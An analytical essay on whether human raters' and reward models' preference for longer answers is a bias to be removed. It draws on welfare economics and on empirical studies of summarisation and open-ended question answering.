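*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification itself. It distinguishes procedural rationality (roughly, reasoning well) from structural rationality (roughly, having attitudes that fit together), and argues that purification can rest on structural rationality and so doesn't need an inner rational agent. Even if this argument succeeds, it gives little support to debiasing. A rater who always prefers fuller answers is as consistent as one who always prefers brief ones, so making their preferences coherent wouldn't make either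 more indifferent to length.

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) avoids the dispute by defining welfare in terms of choices instead of hidden objectives. It describes each choice as a set of options together with "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may affect behaviour but a planner treats as irrelevant, such as the time of day or which option is the default. Roughly, option $x$ ranks above option $y$ if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. If choices conflict across conditions, the two options have no ranking, and the planner has to accept the ambiguity.

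Their framework also lets an analyst set aside choices made in suspect conditions. In Infante and colleagues' summary, conditions are suspect if they impair someone's ability to attend to information, process it or carry out a decision. Suppose our rater picks the long cough answer when she has one minute and the short one when she has ten. Her choices together don't rank the answers, but if we discard the one-minute choice as suspect, the short answer ranks higher.

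This suggests discarding hasty comparisons and keeping careful ones, whichever answer they favoured, instead of subtracting $b$. Careful raters might prefer the long answer to another question, and this method would keep that preference. It requires knowing the conditions in which raters made their choices, and it can leave many pairs without a ranking.

### Whether liking length is an error

Bernheim and Rangel also distinguish ancillary conditions from features of the option itself by asking what stays the same when someone else makes the decision. A red car is red whoever picks it, so a planner can take guidance from the colour its owner would choose. The time at which a person chooses does not carry over to the planner's decision, because it is a fact about the chooser.

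By this test, length is a feature of the answer. A 400-word answer is 400 words long whoever selects it, and its reader has to read all of it. The rater's time limit and the position of the answers on her screen are ancillary conditions. A preference for longer answers would then be a preference about the answer itself, and so not a distortion by default. Bernheim and Rangel allow that analysts may classify conditions differently, but a debiaser who treats length as an ancillary condition needs a reason.

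In some cases, there is good reason not to count a preference for a longer response as a true preference. Many raters probably use length as a sign of thoroughness. If a rater wanted a thorough answer and the extra text is only repetition, she has made a mistake by her own standards. But a reader who has finished a long explanation and found it reassuring has not made that mistake. Someone could still think the short answer would have served that reader better, but that is a view about what is good for readers rather than what they prefer.

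Infante and colleagues argue that a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate may be acting in the child's interests, but the child's wish for chocolate isn't a mistake, since chocolate really is pleasant to eat. A developer can likewise sensibly decide that an assistant ought to be brief, but can't then justify the decision as simply giving people what they want. Economists face the same problem, and Thoma (2020), who considers the argument against purification powerful, asks how welfare economics can still avoid paternalism when people's choices shift with context.

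Haste can also favour short answers, since a tired rater may pick the one she can finish reading. If some errors favour longer answers and others favour shorter ones, $b$ is only their net effect, and a single correction can fix the average while making individual judgements worse.

### Whether the error can be subtracted

Suppose that some of the liking for length is an error. To subtract it, researchers need its size, which preference pairs alone don't reveal.

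Some economists attempt this kind of subtraction. Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker considered a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey about risky choices. They proposed fitting a model that includes psychological effects, such as giving too much weight to small probabilities. The physician would then replace those effects with the values that standard decision theory prescribes and use the resulting model to choose. Fitting a length term to a reward model and then setting it to zero follows the same procedure.

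Infante and colleagues object that the fitted model shows only that people choose *as if* they had misjudged the probabilities, not that they did misjudge them. Someone who has just been told that an outcome has a 1% chance would presumably say 1% if asked. Similarly, a positive length term shows only that raters choose as if they valued extra words. Setting the term to zero treats every reason they might have had for preferring a longer response as the same error.

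They recommend a more modest aim, which they call regularisation. An analyst may simplify messy choices to fit a useful model, as long as the analyst doesn't claim to have uncovered what the person really wanted. They compare this to an economist giving every worker a single home address because the model needs one, although some workers have two homes and others have none.

I think this is too weak a defence for papers that claim to restore true preference, but it would suit many debiasing methods well.

 

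A developer could say openly that zero is a design choice and defend it by its results, for example by showing that readers understand the answers better.

### When raters disagree

Even if each rater had a settled preference about length, a reward model gives an answer one score for everybody. Suppose half the raters choose the longer answer 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time. The longer answer wins 50% of the time overall, so the reward model learns to give it a score lead of zero. Preference would be independent of length on average, even though every rater cares about length a good deal. If the first group made up 70% of raters, the longer answer would win 62% of the time and the learned lead would be 0.49, while the correct lead would be 1.39 for the first group and −1.39 for the second.

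Real raters often disagree. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), Ouyang and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's InstructGPT on rankings by 40 contractors, reported 72–77% agreement without correcting for chance. Two raters choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so 75% agreement is halfway between chance and full agreement.

Experts don't necessarily agree more than other raters do. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 language model responses to invented mental health messages. After training together for 90 minutes, they independently scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and correctness. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 means full agreement and anything below 0.40 counts as poor.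 Over all the ratings, only about 27% of the variation reflected differences between the responses.

The psychiatrists agreed least on how clearly a response acknowledged the limits of an AI system. One gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, and explained in an interview that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The stricter standard takes extra words to meet, so the two could disagree about whether adding a sentence improves an answer. Their average marks were 2.1 and 3.8, and the midpoint of about 3 represents neither view.

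Some of this disagreement would disappear in preference pairs, because a psychiatrist who marks everything one point lower than a colleague would still pick the same answer from each pair. But the psychiatrist who gave nearly every response a 2 would see ties where the colleague saw clear differences, and interviews with all three suggested that they held different views of good care. The team had also chosen three people with different specialties and approaches. Their study shows that trained experts can disagree on principle, but not how common this is, and it didn't measure preferences about length.

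Lamparth and colleagues use this study in an appendix to argue that any measure of a reward model's biases depends on whose labels the model is compared with. Lamparth also co-wrote the study, so the appendix doesn't add independent support. But it cites separate evidence from Findeis and colleagues, who tested how well simple rules predict human choices. A rule favouring neutrality over information matched 58.0% of the relevant choices in PRISM, a preference dataset, but only 40.8% in data from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. Giving more information usually takes more words, so the two groups of raters may well differ about length too.

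Lamparth and colleagues add that published labels can hide such differences. In one set of expert preferences, researchers estimated how strongly each annotator responded to a difference in quality, but left those estimates out of the released labels. Anyone who trains on the labels can't recover each annotator's sensitivity to quality.

### Side by side or one at a time

A single rater's preference about length can also reverse depending on whether she rates answers separately or compares them side by side. When rating them separately, she might give the short cough answer 5 out of 5 because it resolves the question, and the long one 4 because it takes a while to reach the point. When comparing them, she might notice what the short answer leaves out and choose the long one.

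A model of shopping by Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, which Infante and colleagues discuss, may explain why this could happen. In the model, buyers pay most attention to the attributes on which an option differs most from the average option. Two correct answers to the same question differ little in accuracy but may differ fourfold in length, so a side-by-side comparison would draw attention to length. That could favor the longer answer if the rater associates length with care, or the shorter one if the rater associates it with padding. Applying the model to chatbot answers is an extrapolation, but the mug experiment shows that a change of procedure alone can more than double a valuation.

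Neither format is clearly the better measure of true preference. Side-by-side comparison makes omissions easier to spot, while rating one answer at a time is closer to what users do, since they usually see only one. A debiaser who treats either format as true will find a length bias in the other, and the direction of that bias will depend on which format they chose.

### Whether preference is the right target

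Perhaps developers should aim for something other than preference. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference as a ranking that covers everything a person considers relevant. He argues that satisfying preferences is not the same as making someone better off, partly because preferences can rest on false beliefs. A reader may prefer the cough answer that sounds more reassuring and then wait too long to see a doctor. Hausman still supports purifying preferences when economists use them as evidence of well-being. However, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in *'On the Econ within'* that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

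One alternative is to train directly on how readers fare. Length would then matter only through its effects, so there would be no need to decide whether a liking for length is an error. But Bernheim argues that inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly both raise serious conceptual difficulties. Readers' reports of how much an answer helped would also depend on context. When people judge their satisfaction with life, for instance, they give extra weight to whatever they happen to be thinking about.

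Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, proposing that AI systems meet standards appropriate to their social roles, agreed on by the people affected, instead of matching preferences. They argue that preferences fail to capture much of what people value, and that people may hold values that can't be measured on a common scale. For the cough question, developers would ask how much a responsible medical adviser ought to explain, and raters would judge answers against that standard.

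Such a standard could justify a long answer that most raters find tedious, or a short one they find thin. The people setting it would still have to resolve disagreements like the one between the psychiatrists, who differed over what an AI system owes someone in distress. More ratings would show how many people hold each view, but wouldn't settle which view the standard should adopt.

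## Length and quality in summarisation

Zhao and colleagues named summarisation as a task in which people tend to prefer longer answers. But a summary also has to be short enough to save the reader time, so people may prefer longer summaries up to some length and shorter ones beyond it. Whether a study finds a preference for longer summaries would then depend on whether the summaries it compares are below or above that length.

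### What changes as a summary gets longer

Coverage is the share of the source's important information that a summary includes. Adding a sentence can't lower coverage, and raises it if the sentence contains something important that was missing. The gains tend to shrink as the summary gets longer, because a sensible writer includes the most important points first.

Faithfulness is whether the source supports what the summary claims. Each extra claim adds a chance of error. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being unsupported, a summary with five claims is entirely faithful about 90% of the time, and one with ten claims about 82% of the time. The expected share of supported claims is 98% in both, so longer summaries look less faithful only if we score the summary as a whole rather than claim by claim.

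A summary is concise if it uses no more words than its content needs. Padding makes it less concise, but a sentence that adds an important fact need not. A rater scoring conciseness, however, may simply mark down the longer text.

Different qualities of a summary can favour different lengths. *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (2025) tested language models at 50, 100 and 150 tokens. Factual consistency was best at 50 tokens, while the overall rating was highest at 150. The paper takes the overall rating as a sign that people prefer more comprehensive summaries, but the rating appears to come from a language model, so it is weak evidence of what people prefer.

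### OpenAI's length control

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early demonstration of RLHF, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts whose authors had added a short summary. The team kept only posts where that summary was 24 to 48 tokens long, to limit the effect of length on quality. Raters then compared summaries of the same post to supply the preference pairs for RLHF.

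Even within that narrow range, raters tended to prefer longer summaries and the models converged to the longest length allowed, according to OpenAI's post about the same work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. Raters preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to those written by the original posters about 70% of the time.

To estimate how much of this came from length, the team fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices. It amounts to the Bradley–Terry formula with a length term added to the first summary's lead:

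$$d = q_A - q_B + \beta \log\frac{l_A}{l_B}$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the estimated qualities of the two summaries' writers (a model or the post's author), $l_A$ and $l_B$ are the lengths, and $\beta$ is the strength of the link with length. Setting the lengths equal makes the last term zero and leaves only the difference between the writers. Length-controlled win rates for chatbots rest on the same idea.

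With length controlled in this way, raters would still prefer the model's summaries about 65% of the time. The model's lead in $d$ falls from 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounts for a little over a quarter of it. Length also explained about a third of the model's advantage over a same-sized model trained only to imitate the authors' summaries.

The missing five points cannot be attributed to bias alone. When raters scored separate qualities, the model trained on human feedback had a particularly large advantage in coverage, which a few extra words can improve. The regression has no term for coverage, so $\beta$ combines the value of added information with any liking for length itself. Setting the length term to zero removes both. Stiennon and colleagues described the target length as implicitly part of the task.

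The value of $\beta$ also partly reflects how the developers ranked the qualities of a good summary. The raters' instructions listed six, in this order: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Raters were to give more weight to those near the top. A rater who chose a longer summary because it captured more of the post's essence was following the instructions, even if the shorter one was more concise. The same people might well have chosen differently if concision had come first.

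The rise in ratings with length also reflects the length limit. A 24-token summary of a post several hundred words long has to leave out most of the post, so doubling its length can add a good deal. This gives us little evidence about whether people would prefer 400 tokens to 200. In tests on news articles, ratings again rose with length, but the model trained on Reddit posts wrote summaries that were short for news.

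In one experiment, people edited summaries to improve them, and raters and a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model then compared the edited versions with the originals. When the edit had made the summary shorter, raters chose the edited version about three-quarters of the time, while the reward model scored it higher less than two-thirds of the time. The raters were evidently not just picking the longer text, and the reward model undervalued the shorter, improved summaries relative to the raters' choices.

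### Counting facts and asking for ratings

How strongly ratings follow length also depends on what the raters judge. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) introduced RoSE, a benchmark of human judgements of summaries, and used it to compare four ways of collecting those judgements. In three of them, raters used a 1-to-5 scale to score 12 systems' summaries of 100 news articles. In the fourth, annotators counted facts in summaries of 500 articles.

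| What people judged | What they had besides the summary | Correlation with length within an article | Correlation with length across systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good the summary seems | Nothing | 0.431 | 0.833 |
| Whether it captures all and only the key points | The article | 0.545 | 0.875 |
| Whether its information is similar to that of a reference summary | The reference summary | −0.107 | −0.550 |
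| How many of the reference summary's facts it contains | The reference summary and its facts | 0.315 | about 0.76 |

For the within-article figures, the team correlated the 12 systems' scores with their summary lengths for each article, then averaged the correlations over articles. For the figures across systems, they averaged each system's scores and lengths before correlating them. Averaging first removes much of the noise, which helps explain why these correlations are larger, but it leaves only 12 data points. The 0.76 was calculated from the systems' published averages.

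For the fact count, the team split each reference summary into short statements (for example, that David Ospina plays for Arsenal), and annotators marked which ones appeared in a system's summary. These annotators agreed with each other far more than the raters did. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was about 0.76 for the fact count and between 0.22 and 0.35 for the ratings.

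These facts come from the reference summary, not the full article, so the count leaves out anything found only in the article. One football article covered a collision between Ospina, a goalkeeper, and Oscar, a Chelsea player. A summary by BRIO, a model trained specifically for summarisation, contained 77% of the reference facts in 44 words. One by GPT-3, a general language model from OpenAI, contained 33% in 58 words. GPT-3's summary included a sentence on television pundits' opinions, which the reference left out. Raters who had the article gave GPT-3's summary 4.00 and BRIO's 3.33. They may have valued the pundits' opinions or just liked a longer, more polished text, and the fact count doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

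Longer summaries contained more of the reference facts, but each additional fact took many extra words. The system with the shortest summaries averaged 55.5 words and included 36.4% of the facts, while the one with the longest averaged 77.6 words and included 44.5%. References had about 11 facts each, so the extra 22 words added roughly one fact. Another system included 44.6% with an average of only 70.6 words. In the XSum dataset, where systems averaged 20 to 25 words, the within-article correlation between length and fact count was only 0.081.

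Even raters who had never seen the article gave longer summaries higher scores, though they couldn't have known how much of it a summary covered. Liu and colleagues suspect that people have a general preference that affects their judgement even when they do have the article. In a small check on four annotators, with around 20 examples each, annotators' scores with the article correlated at 0.404 with their own scores without it, but at only 0.188 with other annotators' scores with it.

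However, someone who hasn't seen an article may reasonably guess that a fuller summary covers more of it. If that guess were usually wrong, showing raters the article should have weakened the correlation with length. Instead, the correlation rose from 0.431 to 0.545. We would expect this if the longer summaries covered more, but it could also happen if raters skimmed the article and kept trusting their first impression. The question specified "all and only" the important aspects, so a careful rater should have marked down unimportant additions.

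Length doesn't fully explain the ratings. Summaries by GPT-3 and by BART, a smaller model, both averaged 69.5 words, but raters who had the article gave GPT-3 an average of 3.76 and BART 3.52. The human-written references were the shortest, at 54.9 words, and scored lowest, at 2.94.

Liu and colleagues also report an adjusted fact count with a within-article correlation with length of −0.007. This isn't evidence that good coverage is independent of length, because they designed the adjustment to produce that result. If a summary is longer than the reference, they multiply its fact count by

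$$e^{(1 - |s|/|r|)/\alpha}$$

where $|s|$ and $|r|$ are the lengths of the summary and the reference. They then searched for the value of $\alpha$ that removed the correlation, which was 2 for these articles. The system with the longest summaries had led the one with the shortest by 8.1 percentage points on the plain count. On the adjusted count it led by 0.8. The team calls the adjustment a redundancy penalty, but it applies to extra words whether or not they repeat anything.

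Many debiasing methods take the same step with rewards, and it has the same weakness there. The adjustment is useful for comparing systems under a fixed trade-off between facts and words, but that trade-off didn't come from the data. The paper's broader recommendation avoids the problem by treating length as a separate aspect of quality, since some users prefer short summaries and others prefer informative ones.

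### Ratings of newer models' summaries

Several more recent studies ask people to rate qualities separately, which can reveal a trade-off that one overall score would hide. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) comes close to changing summary length directly. It identifies units inside a language model that affect how much the model writes, then scales them up or down while the model summarises the same sources. People rated 100 examples for each setting. When the model wrote more, informativeness improved and conciseness fell slightly, which the paper describes as an inherent trade-off.

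The intervention changed the content along with the length, so these ratings reflect the total effect. In a case study in the same paper, the summaries got longer by including redundant information from the source. If this was common, raters judged summaries more informative for including material that the researchers considered unnecessary.

*NexusSum* (2025) examined much longer summaries, of Korean television dramas. A language model given a simple prompt asking for 600 words wrote 219 on average, while the NexusSum system, which uses several language model agents, wrote 609. Three experts judged the summaries for key events, factual accuracy and readability. When another agent rewrote NexusSum's output in the more concise and fluent style of the simple-prompt summaries, readability rose by 1.5 points. This suggests that long summaries can be tiring to read, but the study covered only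 three dramas, and the rewriting changed both style and wording, so the gain may have little to do with length.

With current models, overall preference may be a poor guide to a summary's coverage. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people rated human-written summaries alongside those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 lower on coherence than those two models' summaries. The paper suggests this pattern helps explain why studies that ask only for an overall preference often find models competitive with people. Fluency can thus raise overall preference without any gain in coverage, so a study of length would also need to separate the effect of length from that of fluency.

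Researchers can't always recover this from older ratings. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues manually reviewed 284 papers on long-form text generation and found that descriptions of human evaluations often lack important details.

### What equal lengths can show

Another approach is to compare only summaries of about the same length. For *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), researchers selected human-written summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked language models to write summaries of 100 words. The judges were also language models, and a choice counted only if the judge picked the same summary in both orders. The same design would work with human raters, and better length control makes it more practical. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) presents a feedback method that keeps outputs closer to a requested length. Its human raters compared summaries of government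 reports on coherence, consistency and relevance, but not on concision.

Equal lengths help to answer whether one writer is better than another for reasons other than length. They don't show whether length has value. Suppose the value of a summary is $q + \beta l$, where $q$ depends on the writer and $l$ is the length. When two summaries have the same length, the difference in value is

$$(q_A + \beta l) - (q_B + \beta l) = q_A - q_B$$

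The result is the same whether $\beta$ is large, zero or negative. If writer A wins at 100 words, A's advantage doesn't depend on writing more, but people might still prefer 200-word summaries from both writers. The winner may also change with the length. A writer who is good at choosing the three most important facts may be less good at organising twenty.

Estimating $\beta$ requires summaries of the same source at different lengths. Stiennon and colleagues' regression and the within-article correlations in RoSE both use such summaries, and in both, people's overall judgements favoured longer ones. This is evidence against within-prompt independence in raters' recorded preferences, at least for short summaries of Reddit posts and news. It doesn't establish that preference keeps rising with length, or that careful readers would agree with the raters. It also doesn't test pooled independence,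 because both analyses compare summaries of the same text.

Neither study tests whether preference is independent of length when content is fixed. Raters may have chosen longer summaries only for the information in them, in which case extra words that added no information would not improve a summary and could make it worse. The RoSE data could be used for a rough check, by comparing summaries of the same article that contain the same reference facts in different numbers of words. But the longer summary might contain other facts from the article, as GPT-3's did with the pundits, so someone would have to match the summaries on all their content. In a cleaner experiment, an editor would write the same facts at two lengths, and people who had read the source would choose the version they preferred.

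## Length and quality in open-ended question answering

No source text limits the content of answers to open-ended questions, so longer answers tend to differ from shorter ones in many ways besides length. Some studies count which answers people chose, while others first try to remove the differences other than length.

### Counting choices

WebGPT's annotators chose the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs, and the figure in Zhao and colleagues' test data was 58%. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) found that the chosen answers in 14 widely used preference datasets were generally longer than the rejected ones.

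They take this as a sign that human labellers prefer longer answers, but not all of the 14 datasets record human choices. One replaces the positive examples with answers written by GPT-4. Another uses a reward model's scores as its gold standard, so any length bias in that model would carry over into the labels.

Counts also don't reveal why the longer answer won. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for the reasons behind choices in seven datasets without deciding in advance what those reasons might be. An embedding model turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the team subtracted one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learned to describe each difference using a few features out of a possible 32. A language model looked at pairs where a feature was strong and put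 the feature into words, such as "uses emojis". Finally, the team estimated how well each feature predicts choices by modelling the first answer's lead, $d$ in the Bradley–Terry formula, as

$$d = \alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\Delta\ell$$

Here $z_j$ is how much more of feature $j$ the first answer has, $\Delta\ell$ is how many more words it has, and $\alpha$ is a constant. As in Stiennon and colleagues' regression for summaries, the length term lets the team compare answers as if they were equally long. Without that term, features resembling length appeared among the predictors, so length helps predict choices in this kind of data.

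Several of the features that matter at equal length probably also go along with length:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate at equal length (points) | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
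| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises practical steps over general advice on mindset | +17 | 15% |

LMArena is another name for Chatbot Arena, and HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. In Community Alignment, annotators compared four answers that a single language model wrote to reflect diverse values.

Refusals are usually short, so they alone could create a correlation between length and preference. Suppose that 16 of every 100 comparisons pair a short refusal with a long answer, and that the refusal loses 13 of them. If people chose the longer answer in exactly half of the other 84, the longer answer would still win 55 of the 100 comparisons, which is about the rate in WebGPT. People in this example prefer answers to refusals but don't care about length.

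In HH-RLHF, annotators can prefer the shorter answer. They tend to reject answers that go along with violent or illegal requests, so they choose a short refusal when that is the alternative. This fits the negative correlation between reward and length that Singhal and colleagues found when they trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness. Whether people seem to prefer longer answers can therefore depend on how many harmful requests a dataset contains and who judged the answers.

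Formatting is a similar complication. Answers with headings and lists often have more content to organise, so some of the apparent preference for length on LMArena may be a preference for clear layout. People also disagree about layout. In Community Alignment, answers written in paragraphs instead of bullet points had a win rate 48 points lower, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. Their model uses the same length coefficient for every annotator, so it doesn't show whether people disagree as much about length.

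A dataset can't be used to measure a preference for something that hardly varies between its answers, just as summaries of equal length can't be used to measure a preference for length. Movva and colleagues found that answers in PRISM, which come from 21 different language models, differ a good deal in style, tone and willingness to answer, while those in Community Alignment differ more in topic and have a fairly consistent style.

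These results don't cover questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and coding. The team removed them because correctness might dominate people's choices there. The team also doesn't claim that any of the features cause people's choices.

### Asking for more detail

Instead of waiting for answers to differ, researchers can ask a model for a shorter or more detailed one. Hu and colleagues did this to test their theory of why longer answers win. They split the quality of an answer into two parts:

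$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the instruction, $z$ is the answer and $e$ is the judge. $D$ is desirability, the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It reflects matters such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, and the definition makes it independent of length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which generally grows with length. They measure it by conditional entropy, which captures roughly how varied the text is, so repeating a sentence adds nothing.

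On this theory, length matters because longer answers contain more information. To test it, the team used the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chatbots. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers.

The first set of experiments was meant to vary desirability while holding information mass roughly constant. GPT-4's answers lost heavily to its ordinary ones when it was told to be biased, inconsistent, illogical or toxic, and did better when it was told to reason soundly. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the result lost to the single copy. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost.

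So GPT-4 as a judge did not simply reward word count. But repetition is an unusually obvious kind of padding. A judge could reject it and still favor an answer that spreads two paragraphs of content over five.

In the second set of experiments, the instructions asked for concise or detailed answers. The detailed answers beat the ordinary ones, which beat the concise ones. The team also ran a human study with 25 technology industry professionals or researchers who knew about language models. Participants saw two answers side by side in random positions. The usual reference was GPT-4's ordinary answer, which averaged 364 words. For a second comparison, GPT-4 wrote reference answers in five length ranges, from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and each test answer was compared with a reference in its own range.

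| Instruction to GPT-4 | Win rate against usual reference, human judges | Win rate against usual reference, GPT-4 as judge | Win rate against reference of similar length, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 58.9% |

In this study, people clearly preferred longer answers to the same question, which is evidence that their recorded choices were not independent of length within a prompt. They also disliked the concise answers more than GPT-4 did, contrary to the usual complaint that model judges overvalue length and people don't.

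When the references were of similar length, the detailed answers' lead over an even split fell from 11.6 points to 6.0, so about half of the lead depended on the answers being longer than the reference. Matching the lengths also removed the advantage of extra content, as Stiennon and colleagues' regression did, so that half isn't necessarily bias.

The concise answers still lost about 70% of the time to references of similar length, so their shortness doesn't fully explain why people rejected them. The instruction asked for only the most crucial points, and GPT-4 may have left out things that people wanted. The length matching was also loose, since a 50-word answer and a 190-word reference would both fall in the lowest range.

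Hu and colleagues also gave these answers to ten reward models. All ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest, which the team describes as length bias. But people ranked the answers in the same order, so the order alone can't show a bias. The gaps between the scores are more informative. The average reward across the ten models was 1.16 for concise answers, 3.23 for ordinary ones and 4.09 for detailed ones.

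By the Bradley–Terry formula, those averages imply that people would choose the concise answer over the ordinary one 11% of the time and the detailed answer over the ordinary one 70% of the time. The human figures were 10.8% and 61.6%. This comparison is rough, because the models use different scales and an average gap hides variation between questions. Taken at face value, it suggests that the reward models scored the concise answers accurately relative to the ordinary ones but scored the detailed answers too high. Removing the whole dependence on length would correct that error but create a much larger one among short answers.

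The team used the same matching to test whether preference training improves answers or merely lengthens them. They compared versions of the open model TÜLU 2 before and after training with DPO. The largest version's average answer grew from 184 to 267 words. With GPT-4 as the judge, its win rate rose by 8.3 points against the usual reference and by 7.0 against references of similar length. For the smallest version, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. Most of the improvement remained after matching for length, at least when a model judged the answers.

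### How far the benefit extends

The references in different length ranges provide a rough curve. GPT-4 compared each of them with its own ordinary answer to the same question:

| Average length in words | Average entropy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

Lengthening answers from 146 to 355 words raised the win rate by 27 points. The next two increases of roughly 200 words raised it by 15 and 9 points, and the last increase lowered it by 4. A single slope for length would therefore underestimate the gain from lengthening short answers and wrongly predict a gain for the longest.

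Entropy kept rising after the win rate had begun to fall. Hu and colleagues say this is because excessively long answers can become less desirable, for example by being less consistent. But they define desirability as independent of length. If excessive length can lower desirability, the theory no longer separates length from quality, and someone could explain any pattern of win rates by supposing that desirability had changed by the right amount.

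A simpler explanation is that, as with summaries, each addition to an answer contributes less than the last but still takes time to read. Entropy can't capture this because it measures how varied the text is, not how useful. A 900-word answer to a yes-or-no question may have high entropy but contain very little that the reader wanted.

The longest answers may also have been worse than typical answers of that length. GPT-4 had to write 800 to 1,000 words regardless of the question, so it probably padded many of these answers. The fall at the end of the curve doesn't show that people would dislike a 900-word answer to a question that needs one.

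The curve also doesn't show where human preference would peak. In one of the team's examples, which asks whether a sarcastic tweet is offensive, GPT-4 chose an answer of around 600 words, but people chose a much shorter one, presumably because the question was simple. If such cases are common, human preference would stop rising at a shorter length than GPT-4's did. The best length also clearly differs between questions, which a curve averaged over 805 instructions doesn't show.

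### Adding words and nothing else

Asking for detail changes an answer's content as well as its length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to produce pairs of answers that differed only in length. GPT-4o answered 100 single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. It then rewrote each answer to be longer, with instructions to change nothing else, and rewrote the longer version to be shorter again. People compared the two rewrites. The double rewriting follows the RATE method of Reber and colleagues, which aims to cancel out the accidental changes that come with any rewriting.

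Three crowdworkers judged each pair of answers, choosing one or calling a tie, and had to justify their choice in writing. They had passed a screening test for AI tasks and spent about four minutes on each judgement, so they chose more carefully than people making very quick judgements.

The majority preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of cases, while four reward models preferred it in 60.1% on average. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-3.7-Sonnet also judged the pairs, and length was one of the two features on which their judgments differed most from people's. This is a reason for caution about the results above that used GPT-4 as the only judge.

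If preference were independent of length when content is held fixed, people should have chosen the longer version about half the time. They chose it a third of the time, which suggests that the direct effect of length is negative, perhaps because readers resent spending time on words that tell them nothing. If so, a reward model that ignores length would still overrate padded answers, because it would score them the same as the shorter ones.

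However, the judges disagreed a lot about individual pairs. Excluding ties and three-way splits left 89 pairs, and 33.7% is 30 of them. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. The average was 71.9%, so the votes were unanimous on only 14 of the 89 pairs. Three people tossing coins would average 75% on this measure, or slightly less if they sometimes called a tie.

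The overall preference for shorter answers is still unlikely to be an accident, since a split at least as uneven as 30–59 would occur by chance well under 1% of the time. But the judges showed no sign of agreeing on which questions were better served by the longer answer. If the longer version had clearly helped on only some questions, more of the votes should have been unanimous. The same procedure did produce agreement about formatting, where crowdworkers were unanimous on 40 of 95 pairs.

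Low agreement also makes it hard to say how often a reward model is wrong about a particular pair. The team fine-tuned their reward models on 1,000 extra examples in which a good answer beat a lengthened version of a worse one. This made the models choose the longer version 15.2 points less often, which brought their average closer to people's. Their disagreement with the human majority fell by only 3.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0, so there is no clear evidence that their individual choices became more human. The majorities were so unstable that there may have been little for the models to match.

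The rewriting probably also changed more than length. In the paper's example, a 10-word answer on the benefits of exercise is expanded to 41 words. The longer version adds new information, including that the exercise might be jogging or cycling, that it should last at least 30 minutes a day, and that it lowers levels of cortisol, a hormone associated with stress. It also replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification through resistance training", which is harder to read.

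The longer version's added information should have helped it, but its heavier style should have counted against it. In a separate test of technical language, crowdworkers preferred the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. Some of the apparent dislike of length may therefore be a dislike of how GPT-4o writes when it has to lengthen an answer. The type of question also matters. Single-sentence questions often have short answers, so people might have chosen differently if they had asked for a travel plan or an explanation of a legal dispute.

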